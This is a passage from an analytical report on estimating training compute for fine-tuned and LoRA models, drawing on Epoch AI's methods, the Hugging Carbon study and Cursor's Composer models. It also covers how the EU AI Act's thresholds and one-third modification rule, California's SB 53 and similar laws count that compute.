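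For example, the developers of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported that its largest version took roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, or the equivalent on many. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B to use both methods. Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from 1.72 million A100 hours at 40% utilisation, and 8.4 × 10^23 from 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The two estimates differ by only 9%, but this agreement depends on the assumed 40%. At 30% or 50% utilisation, the same hours give 5.8 or 9.7 × 10^23. The database also lists a utilisation of 41.9% for this model, which appears to be a calculated value, since dividing 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a figure between the two estimates, by the chips' peak output over those hours gives the same percentage.

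When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models with known compute and uses them to estimate the compute that matches the new model's scores. This method suits fine-tuned models poorly because the estimate could attribute improvements made after pre-training to extra compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites evidence that such improvements can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

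Each database entry has a confidence grade representing a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of 31. An estimate that needs only a utilisation guess can still be Confident. MedBERT, a medical language model, is rated Likely because its developers reported training for a week on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the result fourfold. GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

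Reinforcement learning makes GPU hours harder to convert into FLOP. The model spends much of the time generating answers to learn from, which uses chips less efficiently than training does. In one analysis, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning but 5–20% for reinforcement learning. For a million hours on H800 chips, these assumptions give 5.3 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.8 × 10^23 to 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. An analyst who doesn't know how the developer divided the hours can therefore only narrow the compute to a sevenfold range.

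### How the database records fine-tuned models

The database has separate columns for a model's base, its fine-tuning compute and its total training compute. The total includes the base model's training, so it greatly overstates the compute used by a developer who only fine-tuned the model. But the training time column excludes time spent training a previously published base, so dividing total compute by training time gives a meaningless speed for a fine-tuned model.

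To find the size of a modification relative to its base, an analyst has to subtract first:

modification ÷ base = fine-tuning compute ÷ (total compute − fine-tuning compute)

Dividing fine-tuning compute by the total, instead of by the base model's compute, makes little difference for small modifications but understates large ones. If fine-tuning accounts for 75% of the total, it took three times as much compute as training the base model.

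Compute figures are often missing. Epoch AI names a base model for 709 entries in its database and gives fine-tuning compute for 260, so at least 449 entries with a known base model have no fine-tuning figure. Total training compute is available for 1,429 models, or 38% of the database.

The fine-tuning column can also include work by the original developer. Epoch AI counts a phase as fine-tuning if the developers describe it that way or if it clearly starts from a pre-trained model. Its documentation gives one multiplier for the backward pass and no separate one for frozen weights. An analyst who applies the standard formula to a LoRA job will therefore get a result 50% too high, an error well within Epoch AI's narrowest confidence interval.

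### The Hugging Carbon study

*Hugging Carbon* uses this kind of inference to estimate the carbon emissions from training 5,227 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 5,000 downloads as of August 2025. The estimated total is about 60,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, give or take 24,000. Where developers report neither emissions nor energy use, the study usually estimates FLOP first, then converts FLOP to electricity use and electricity use to emissions.

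Only 18% of the models' developers name the GPU they used, and 3.4% give the training time. An AI system based on GPT-4o searched model cards, papers and websites for missing details, and five people checked a sample of its work. Where token counts were missing, the study inferred them from the dataset size and number of epochs, or from the number of training steps and the batch size. It then sorted the models by how much information was available:

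| What is known | How the study estimates emissions | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and GPU hours, or total FLOP | Calculates them from energy use or FLOP | 742 |
| Enough to work out FLOP, but not the hardware or running time | Assumes typical hardware and overheads | 2,623 |
| The parameter count at most | Extrapolates from model size, or uses the average for similar models | 3,273 |

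The last column adds up to 6,638, the number of repositories before the study removed duplicates. Nearly half are in the last row.

To test its methods, the study hid information about well-documented models and re-estimated their emissions. The median error was 57% when the FLOP count was available and 99% when emissions had to be estimated from the parameter count. In a separate comparison that excluded extreme cases, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of published emissions.

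The study attributes 66% of its uncertainty to FLOP estimates, but that figure mostly follows from the errors it assumed, which were 30% for FLOP, 20% for hardware and 10% for the electricity supply. The squares of independent errors add, so these assumptions alone give FLOP a 64% share.

Converting the study's emissions back into compute also requires care, because its average for language models, 0.13 tonnes per 10^18 FLOP, is inconsistent with its GPT-3 figures. At that rate, the 552 tonnes it cites for GPT-3 would correspond to 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, but it gives the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about 74 times as much. The unit should probably be 10^21 FLOP, since the study's settings for an A100 on average world electricity give about 0.45 tonnes per 10^21 FLOP before overheads.

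For LoRA on language models, the study reduces the weight of frozen parameters:

training compute = 6 × (reuse factor × frozen parameters + trainable parameters) × D

It sets the reuse factor between 0.2 and 0.5, a range it calls empirical, on the grounds that frozen weights still require some forward-pass computation during training. The factor would have to be two thirds to match the derived count, as the table shows for the reference LoRA job.

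| Reuse factor | FLOP per frozen weight per token | Result (FLOP) | Share of the derived count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (bottom of the study's range) | 1.2 | 0.39 × 10^19 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 (forward pass only) | 2 | 0.64 × 10^19 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (top of the range) | 3 | 0.97 × 10^19 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 (derived) | 4 | 1.29 × 10^19 | 1.00 |

Every value in the study's range gives a result 25% to 70% too low. At 0.2, the formula does not cover the forward pass. Correcting the factor would add at most about 9,000 tonnes to the study's 60,000, which is well within the stated uncertainty. That upper limit assumes that all the fine-tuned models, which account for about 4,000 tonnes, were LoRA models counted at the lowest factor.

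For vision and multimodal models, the study leaves out LoRA training on the grounds that it takes several orders of magnitude less compute than pre-training or full fine-tuning. The gap is often that large for pre-training, but LoRA takes about two thirds as much compute as full fine-tuning on the same data. Including these jobs would raise the totals further, though the published figures don't show by how much.

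The study also makes an adjustment in the opposite direction, multiplying its estimates for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5 to allow for the time chips spend exchanging data. This may improve an estimate of electricity use, but the exchange involves little arithmetic, so the resulting FLOP figure is about 50% too high.

### How large real modifications are

Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, which is one reason they leave it out of legal thresholds. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, except for Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

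Some large language models are now exceptions too. In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, released a coding model, Composer 2. After users found references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had started from that model. Moonshot AI also confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes heavy further training of Kimi K2.5, first with continued pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The reinforcement learning updated all the model's parameters, so the saving from LoRA's frozen weights does not apply to that stage.

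According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot AI had used on the base. Because "about a quarter" is approximate, the ratio could easily be from 2.3 (if the base's share was 30%) to 4 (if it was 20%).

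The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the same remark as saying that the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pre-training. On that reading, Cursor's continued pre-training alone took about three times the base's compute, and reinforcement learning added more. Under either version, the modification took about three times the base's compute or more.

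Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor states that 85% of this model's compute went into additional training. If the other 15% went into training the base model, the additional training used 5.7 times as much compute as the base model's training.

Outsiders cannot easily check these shares. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on deeplearning.ai, lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed, so there is no token count from which to calculate FLOP. The shares would also mean something different if Cursor measured GPU time instead of FLOP. If its chips ran at half the utilisation that Moonshot AI achieved, three times the GPU time on the same type of chip would be only 1.5 times the FLOP.

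An ordinary LoRA job is many orders of magnitude smaller. When a developer trains low-rank adapters in all layers of a dense model on short texts, the model's size cancels out of the comparison:

LoRA ÷ base training = 2/3 × (fine-tuning tokens ÷ base training tokens)

AWS published a token count for its demonstration LoRA job on Llama-3.2-3B. The job processed at most 21,500 tokens. If Meta trained the base model on one trillion tokens, only half as many as it used for Llama 2, the LoRA job took about 0.0000014% as much compute as training the base model. A larger, more typical job of one billion tokens would take 0.07%.

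| Modification | Modification ÷ base | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's LoRA demonstration | 0.0000014% | Base trained on 1 trillion tokens; all ten epochs counted |
| Reference LoRA job, 1 billion tokens | 0.07% | Base trained on 1 trillion tokens |
| Usual fine-tuning, per Heim and Koessler | About 1% | Their estimate from 2024 |
| Largest ordinary case they knew of | About 14% | Same |
| Swift | About 200% | Same |
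| Composer 2 | About 300% | Robinson's "quarter" is a share of total FLOP |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | The remaining 15% is the base, measured in FLOP |

Cursor's models show that a modification can take several times as much compute as the base, but not how often this happens. *Hugging Carbon* does not show how often it happens either, because its averages do not pair each fine-tuned model with its own base.

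### Uncertainty about the base

A company that modifies a model can count its own tokens and parameters, but for the base model it often depends on what another company has disclosed. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. By the 6ND rule, with N as the active parameters, each trillion training tokens took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Using all the parameters instead would make the estimate about 32 times too high. A base trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and one trained on 30 trillion would have taken twice that. If the developer started from an earlier checkpoint, the analyst also has to find out how many tokens were used to train that checkpoint.

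The table shows what Epoch AI's confidence grades mean for a modification that seems to take 10% as much compute as its base model, assuming the modifier knows its own compute exactly.

| Knowledge of the base's compute | 90% interval for modification ÷ base |
|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 3.3% to 30% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 1% to 100% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 0.3% to 310% |

By comparison, if the modification is a LoRA job, counting it with 6ND instead of the 4+2 formula changes the 10% to 15%. Uncertainty about the base can therefore matter far more than the choice between these formulas, even when the base estimate has Epoch AI's best grade. However, counting only the adapters produces an error larger than any plausible uncertainty about the base.

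An analyst can remove some of the uncertainty in the ratio between base and modification compute by estimating both the same way. If both estimates use the same parameter count, an error in that count cancels out, and the ratio depends mainly on the two token counts. If the analyst instead estimates the base from GPU hours and the modification from tokens, any error in the assumed utilisation carries over into the ratio.

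## What the laws say must be counted

An accurate count of the operations in a training job can still be the wrong number for a legal test, because some laws include work done outside the training run, such as generating data, and exclude work done during it, such as activation recomputation. The EU has the most detailed rules, but they don't specify how to count frozen weights.

### Two definitions in the EU rules

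Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes in this total the compute used for methods meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Neither provision gives a formula for calculating the total.

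The European Commission filled part of this gap in its guidelines of July 2025, which define training compute in two ways:

- **Ordinary general-purpose models:** the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model".
- **Models with systemic risk:** the cumulative compute used to train the model. Providers also use this definition to find out whether a model belongs in this group.

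A provider uses the direct definition for the 10^23 threshold and the cumulative definition for the 10^25 threshold, so one model can have two correct compute figures.

The Commission lists what to include and exclude only for cumulative compute, but it says that cumulative compute should include everything that directly contributes to parameter updates. If a provider may leave an operation out of the cumulative total, that operation can't contribute directly, so the exclusions should apply under both definitions. The inclusions don't necessarily carry over, because cumulative compute can include work that contributes only indirectly.

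### What counts towards the cumulative total

As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table shows how it applies this rule.

| Compute used for | In the cumulative total? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Includes all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples that the developer discards |
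| Training weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes | Includes weights taken from earlier models |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not required | Providers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour) | Not required | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Not required | They help only through what people learn from them |
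| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from another's outputs | Not required | Applies even if the parent is an earlier version of the same model |
| Training reward models and value functions, which score outputs in reinforcement learning | Not required | Applies to other auxiliary models too |
| Activation recomputation | Not required | It only saves memory |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

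In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined compute thresholds for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recommend not counting compute used to generate any synthetic data that other models could reuse, even if the developer keeps the data private, though they acknowledge that recital 111 suggests counting it.

The two approaches also differ on combined models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. By default, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest contribution, 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule on merged weights, all ten contributions are added, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

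### Precision, formulas and the error margin

The European Commission counts operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though chips perform the 8-bit one faster. Storing weights in 4 bits, as QLoRA does, doesn't reduce the count either.

Erben and colleagues also recommend equal treatment, but their suggestion for BitNet, a model design with 1-bit weights, is inconsistent with that. They propose lowering the 6 in the 6ND rule to as little as 0.16, which they calculate from BitNet's lower energy use per operation. Using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations.

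Providers may choose any estimation method. The Commission describes two:

- **From hardware:** the same GPU-time formula that Epoch AI uses.
- **From the model's architecture:** the number of full passes × the operations in each, where a full pass is one forward and one backward pass. For some dense language models, the Commission allows the approximation 6 × P × D.

The hardware formula does not specify whether to use hardware or model utilisation. Model utilisation fits the exclusions better, because hardware utilisation would include recomputed operations, which the Commission lets providers leave out. In the other formula, D includes repeated tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs has a D of about 10 trillion.

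Under the 30% error margin, a provider who reports 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP should believe the true total is between 0.7 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^23. Providers also have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. If a model reaches a threshold that requires notifying the Commission, the provider must report the compute to two significant figures.

Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. That is almost as large as the factor of 1.5 between 6ND and the 4+2 formula for low-rank LoRA. They recommend that providers calculate both estimates and report their geometric mean. Averaging wouldn't correct an error that affects both, such as a logged utilisation figure calculated as if frozen weights were trainable.

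### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The modifier may not know that original figure. If it can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the Commission sets a fixed threshold instead:

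| Original model | Replacement threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model without systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

AWS's meter used the lower of these thresholds in its sample report. The fixed thresholds are a last resort, so a modifier who can estimate the base model's compute from public documents should use the ratio.

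The Commission justifies the rule by saying that it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly and to use a significant amount of new data, which matters for the duties on copyright and on summarising training content. For a model with systemic risk, it also considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks. It does not cite experiments showing that such changes begin at one third.

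The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would therefore catch modifications of large models more easily than similar modifications of small ones.

A modifier that becomes a provider needs to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to carry it too, and the modifier must assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission.

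The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The rule does not apply to the original provider. If the original provider runs a LoRA job on its own model, the Commission treats the job as part of that model's development, and the compute counts toward the cumulative total. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, control of the weights may help determine whether the customer or the service counts as the modifier.

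The one-third rule makes sense only if the modifier compares its own additional compute with the original model's total. The definition of cumulative compute includes the training of any weights that a model starts from. Applying it to the modification would add the base model's entire training compute, so every modification would exceed one third.

The European Commission doesn't say whether to add up the compute from successive modifications. If a company trains a model in three rounds, each taking 15% of the base model's compute, the total of 45% exceeds the one-third threshold, but no single round does. Adding the rounds together fits the rule's purpose better when the company releases a model that contains all three, because the rule concerns how much that model differs from the original.

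### Three readings for frozen weights

The European Commission does not mention frozen weights in its annex on training compute. All eight worked examples estimate compute for a model's original training, where 6 × P × D roughly equals the number of operations performed. The annex can be read in three ways for LoRA.

| Reading | Reference job (FLOP) | Best argument for it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
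| Count only the adapters' own operations | 1.4 × 10^16 | Only adapter weights change | Leaves out operations needed to calculate the updates |
| Count all forward and backward operations performed | 1.29 × 10^19 | Matches the Commission's general formula | The Commission doesn't state the formula for frozen weights |
| Apply 6 × P × D as printed | 1.93 × 10^19 | P is the total number of parameters | Includes weight gradients that the software never computes |

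The definition covers compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, even if that compute isn't performed on the updated weights. With LoRA, this includes the passes through the frozen layers, because the adapter updates can't be calculated without them. A developer could defend the adapter-only reading by arguing that only operations on adapter weights contribute "directly", since only the adapters change. But the forward pass changes no weights in full fine-tuning either, and the Commission clearly counts it.

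The Commission's reason for using a relative threshold is further evidence against the adapter-only reading. It states that the compute for a given modification is typically proportional to the number of parameters in the model. That holds for LoRA when the count includes the frozen weights, but an adapter-only count would depend on the size of the adapters instead.

A developer might also argue that an adapter in a separate file isn't part of "the model", so LoRA updates none of the model's parameters. This would make the legal result depend on how the developer stores the weights. Merging the adapter into the base doesn't change how the modified model behaves, and the modified model needs both the adapter and the base to work.

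Using 6 × P × D for LoRA follows the printed definition of P, but the Commission offers the formula only as an approximation for some models. For the reference job on short texts, the actual count is 33% below the reported figure, just outside the 30% margin. With texts of 4,096 tokens, it is only 22% below, because the formula also leaves out attention, which partly offsets the overcount. On short texts, 6 × P × D is still useful as a quick check, because if the modification is below one third even with the overcount, a more exact count of the modification will also be below one third.

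Counting the operations performed fits the legal text best. The Commission's general formula uses the "total number of operations performed in a full pass", and a full pass in LoRA does not compute gradients for the frozen weights. This gives the 4+2 formula, plus an attention term for long texts.

Erben and colleagues support this reading. They list "partially-frozen model updates" among the operations that directly contribute to parameter updates, and count 4 FLOP per token for a frozen weight instead of 6. They also give the 4+2 formula, but write "active parameters" instead of "trainable parameters". Elsewhere in their guidance, "active parameters" means the parameters a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token, so a developer could easily put the wrong number into the formula.

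Their study is relevant evidence, though it isn't the Commission's official position. They belonged to a group of experts who advised the Commission on the guidelines, and the study and the guidelines use almost the same phrase about parameter updates. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act.

### Text generated during reinforcement learning

Besides updating the weights, reinforcement learning requires generating answers and scoring them. Generating the answers takes forward passes but no backward passes.

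The cumulative definition includes this work. The European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate private training data, even when the developer discards some of the data. Answers the model generates during reinforcement learning fit this description unless the developer publishes them.

The Commission excludes the training of a reward model but does not mention running one to score outputs. Its general rule suggests that running the reward model counts, because the scores help improve the main model. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for auxiliary models that stay frozen and only produce scores or other training signals.

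Under the direct definition, the Commission's text leaves room for dispute even about whether the compute used to generate answers counts. Erben and colleagues would count it, because the answers depend on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training another model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so leaving out generation would omit more than 99% of the compute.

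The Commission discusses direct contributions and synthetic data separately, which suggests that it did not consider generating data a direct contribution, at least when the developer creates a dataset before training begins. Reinforcement learning differs because generation and updates alternate, and each update depends on answers that a recent version of the model has just generated. Counting the compute used to generate these answers fits the purpose of the definition better than excluding it, but the wording is unclear on this point.

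A drafting mistake adds to the uncertainty. The Commission's text multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in a full pass, but the equation below it uses the number of forward passes instead. The two agree in ordinary training, where every forward pass has a backward pass. In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes only a forward pass, which should count as 2 FLOP per parameter, but the equation would add a backward pass and count 6.

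A provider whose model is close to a threshold under the direct definition can report the total with and without generation and explain the difference. This is consistent with the duty to document assumptions.

### Changes since July 2025

The draft guidelines proposed a general-purpose threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and published versions. The European Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP before publication because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and non-profit groups that trained them only for research.

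The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the text to 18 July 2025 and lists no revised version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, which could suggest a new edition, but it still describes a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Its summary of the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mentions no change to how providers count compute.

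The 10^25 threshold is more likely to change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. That would also raise the replacement threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk tenfold, since it is one third of the main threshold.

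Newer guidance may also give compute less weight in deciding who is responsible for a modified model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an FAQ from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to CADE, responsibility may depend on how much the model was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system.

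### Fine-tuning in other laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations. The EU's rules refer only to floating-point operations, so there is some doubt about whether integer operations count.

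SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its wording could be read as requiring a company that fine-tunes another developer's model to include the compute for the original training. Under that reading, even a tiny LoRA job on a base model above the 10^26 threshold would produce a model above it, whichever formula the company used for the adapters. The formula could change the result only if the base model was just below the threshold.

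An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Coverage would therefore have depended on how many operations were counted for the fine-tuning itself.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not specify whether a company that fine-tuned an existing model had to count the compute used to train the original model. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has a threshold of 10^26, which its decree applies to cumulative training compute.

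### Whether to count fine-tuning at all

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning compute out of legal thresholds. Fine-tuning usually uses little compute, so counting it rarely changes a model's classification, but it requires developers to track many more training jobs.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines the gaps that a narrow count can leave. Fine-tuning, reusing or expanding existing models, and spending more compute when a model runs can make a model more capable without a matching increase in the compute that the law counts. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold while building the kind of model the threshold was meant to cover.

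Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, which agrees with Heim and Koessler's general figure. But they also cite an estimate that post-training accounted for about 20% of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, a share that a legal count would miss if it left out post-training.

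They also show why including all fine-tuning would not close the gap. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. This would add only about 2% to the legal total. Counting fine-tuning therefore helps to catch large modifications such as Cursor's, but it can't detect a modification that uses little compute and makes a model much more dangerous.

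Erben and colleagues propose a compromise that includes fine-tuning in the definition but would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. For most models, this would be close to Heim and Koessler's approach in practice. Heim co-authored both studies, although the later one includes a note that its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.

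Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if its compute is below 10^25 FLOP. For modified models, another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection proposes deciding whether a model is new by how much its behaviour has changed. That would more directly address modifications that have large effects despite using little compute, but it would require testing the modified model, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

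## When a counting error changes the classification

A counting error has legal consequences only if the correct and incorrect figures fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Under the EU's one-third rule, the model's size cancels out if the developer trains a dense model on short texts, so the comparison depends on two ratios:

modification ÷ base = (FLOP per parameter per token in the modification ÷ 6) × (modification tokens ÷ original tokens)

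The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token in the original training, when every weight was trainable. The table shows how many tokens a LoRA job can process before it appears to exceed one third.

| Count used for the LoRA job | FLOP per parameter per token | Tokens at which the job reaches one third | If the base used 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 6 | One third of the original tokens | 0.67 trillion |
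| 4+2 formula | 4 | Half the original tokens | 1 trillion |
| Forward pass only | 2 | As many as the original | 2 trillion |
| Adapters only (reference job) | 0.004 | 467 times the original | 930 trillion |

The choice between 6ND and the 4+2 formula therefore matters only for LoRA jobs with between one third and one half as many tokens as the original training. That range is 0.67 to 1 trillion tokens for Llama 2 70B, and 100 to 150 billion for GPT-3, whose published compute implies about 300 billion training tokens. If Meta trained the reference model on one trillion tokens, the reference job would need more than 300 times as many tokens to reach this range. Large adapters narrow the range slightly. With adapters that have 12% as many weights as the base, the 4+2 formula puts the threshold at 42% of the original tokens instead of 50%.

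Counting only the adapters would in effect exempt LoRA from the rule. A developer could train the reference adapters on the whole original dataset hundreds of times and still report less than a third of the original model's training compute.

Mixing two parameter counts can cause a larger error than choosing the wrong formula. Suppose a modifier of Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, counts every parameter for its LoRA job but uses a base estimate that counts only the active ones. The ratio of the job's compute to the base model's is about 32 times too high, and the job appears to exceed one third of the base compute at only 1.5% of the original tokens. This could easily happen with AWS's meter, which counts every expert but relies on the developer to supply the base model's compute.

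Long texts can cause the opposite error. Suppose the original developer trained the reference model on texts of 4,096 tokens and a modifier trains adapters on texts of 32,768. With attention included, each token in the LoRA job takes 1.39 times as much compute as a token in the original training, so the job reaches one third of the original compute at 24% of the original tokens. A job with 30% as many tokens would take 42% of the original compute, but the 4+2 formula would give 20% and 6ND would give 30%, so both would wrongly place the job below the one-third threshold.

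### When the base's compute is unknown

If a modifier can neither know nor estimate the base model's compute, the one-third rule uses a fixed FLOP threshold, so the model's size no longer cancels out. Suppose a company trains low-rank adapters on a dense model with 70 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens. If the base isn't a systemic-risk model, the fixed threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Count | Result (FLOP) | Above the threshold? | Tokens at which the job reaches it |
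|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 4.2 × 10^22 | Yes | 79 billion |
| 4+2 formula | 2.8 × 10^22 | No | 119 billion |
| Forward pass only | 1.4 × 10^22 | No | 238 billion |
| Adapters only, with 0.1% of the base's weights | 4.2 × 10^19 | No | 79 trillion |

The company becomes a provider under 6ND but not under the correct 4+2 formula. Both counts leave out attention. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, including attention would raise the 4+2 count to the threshold at about 13,600 tokens per text.

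A rough lower bound on the base model's training tokens is enough to settle the classification. The replacement threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, and a 70-billion-parameter model would reach 10^23 FLOP after only 238 billion training tokens. If the company can establish that the original developer used more than 300 billion, the job is below one third of the base model's compute by either formula. On Llama 2 70B, the job would take 3.3% of the base model's compute by the 4+2 formula and 5% by 6ND.

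It is less clear when a company counts as unable to estimate the base model's compute. The European Commission refers modifiers to its annex on estimating compute, which asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. A company that knows the base model's compute only to within a factor of three cannot meet that standard and could argue that the replacement threshold applies. But a rough range is enough to classify a job if every value in the range gives the same classification. Using the range fits the Commission's wording better, because the replacement threshold is meant for cases where no estimate is possible.

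### The 30% margin

For a low-rank LoRA job on short texts, the excess in a 6ND count is a third of the reported figure, just outside the European Commission's 30% margin. Larger adapters can bring it inside, depending on which parameters the developer puts into 6ND:

- **Base parameters only:** the excess is 1/3 − (adapter weights ÷ base weights), so it falls within the margin once the adapters reach 3.3% of the base.
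- **Base and adapters:** the excess is 1/3 ÷ (1 + adapter weights ÷ base weights), so the adapters have to reach 11%.

The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which suggests that P includes the adapters. But a developer who merges the adapters into the base ends up with a model of the original size. Rank-256 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B have nearly 9% as many weights as the base. In that case, the excess is about 25% of the reported figure if P leaves out the adapters and 31% if it includes them.

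Text length matters too, because 6ND leaves out attention. For low-rank LoRA on the reference model, the two errors offset each other enough to keep 6ND within the margin for texts of roughly 1,250 to 23,600 tokens. 6ND is too high for shorter texts and too low for longer ones.

Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, a report can be up to 43% above the true count but only 23% below it. A report for the reference job that counts only the adapter falls far outside this range.

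Even an acceptable estimate may not settle a close case. If the company with the 70-billion-parameter base reports 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, the margin extends to 3.6 × 10^22, which is above the replacement threshold. The Commission doesn't explain how to classify a modification when the margin includes the threshold.

The uncertainty is greater when the modifier also has to estimate the base. If both figures can be off by 30%, the true ratio could be anything from 18% to 62% when the reported ratio is one third. The tolerated errors can change the ratio by more than the factor of 1.5 between 6ND and the 4+2 formula.

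### Errors in the threshold itself

A correct count can also lead to the wrong classification if the developer compares it with the wrong threshold. AWS's meter multiplies the base model's compute by 0.30 instead of one third, so it flags LoRA jobs at 45% of the original training tokens instead of 50%. It uses an exact third for its default threshold, so a base model just below 10^23 FLOP gets a higher threshold (3.3 × 10^22) than one at exactly 10^23 (3.0 × 10^22).

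AWS's estimate for Llama-3-70B has a larger effect. AWS takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP as the model's minimum pre-training compute, which gives a threshold of 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta has said it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of which is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Threshold for modifying Llama-3-70B | FLOP | LoRA tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
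| AWS's default, if the base is treated as unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.12 trillion |
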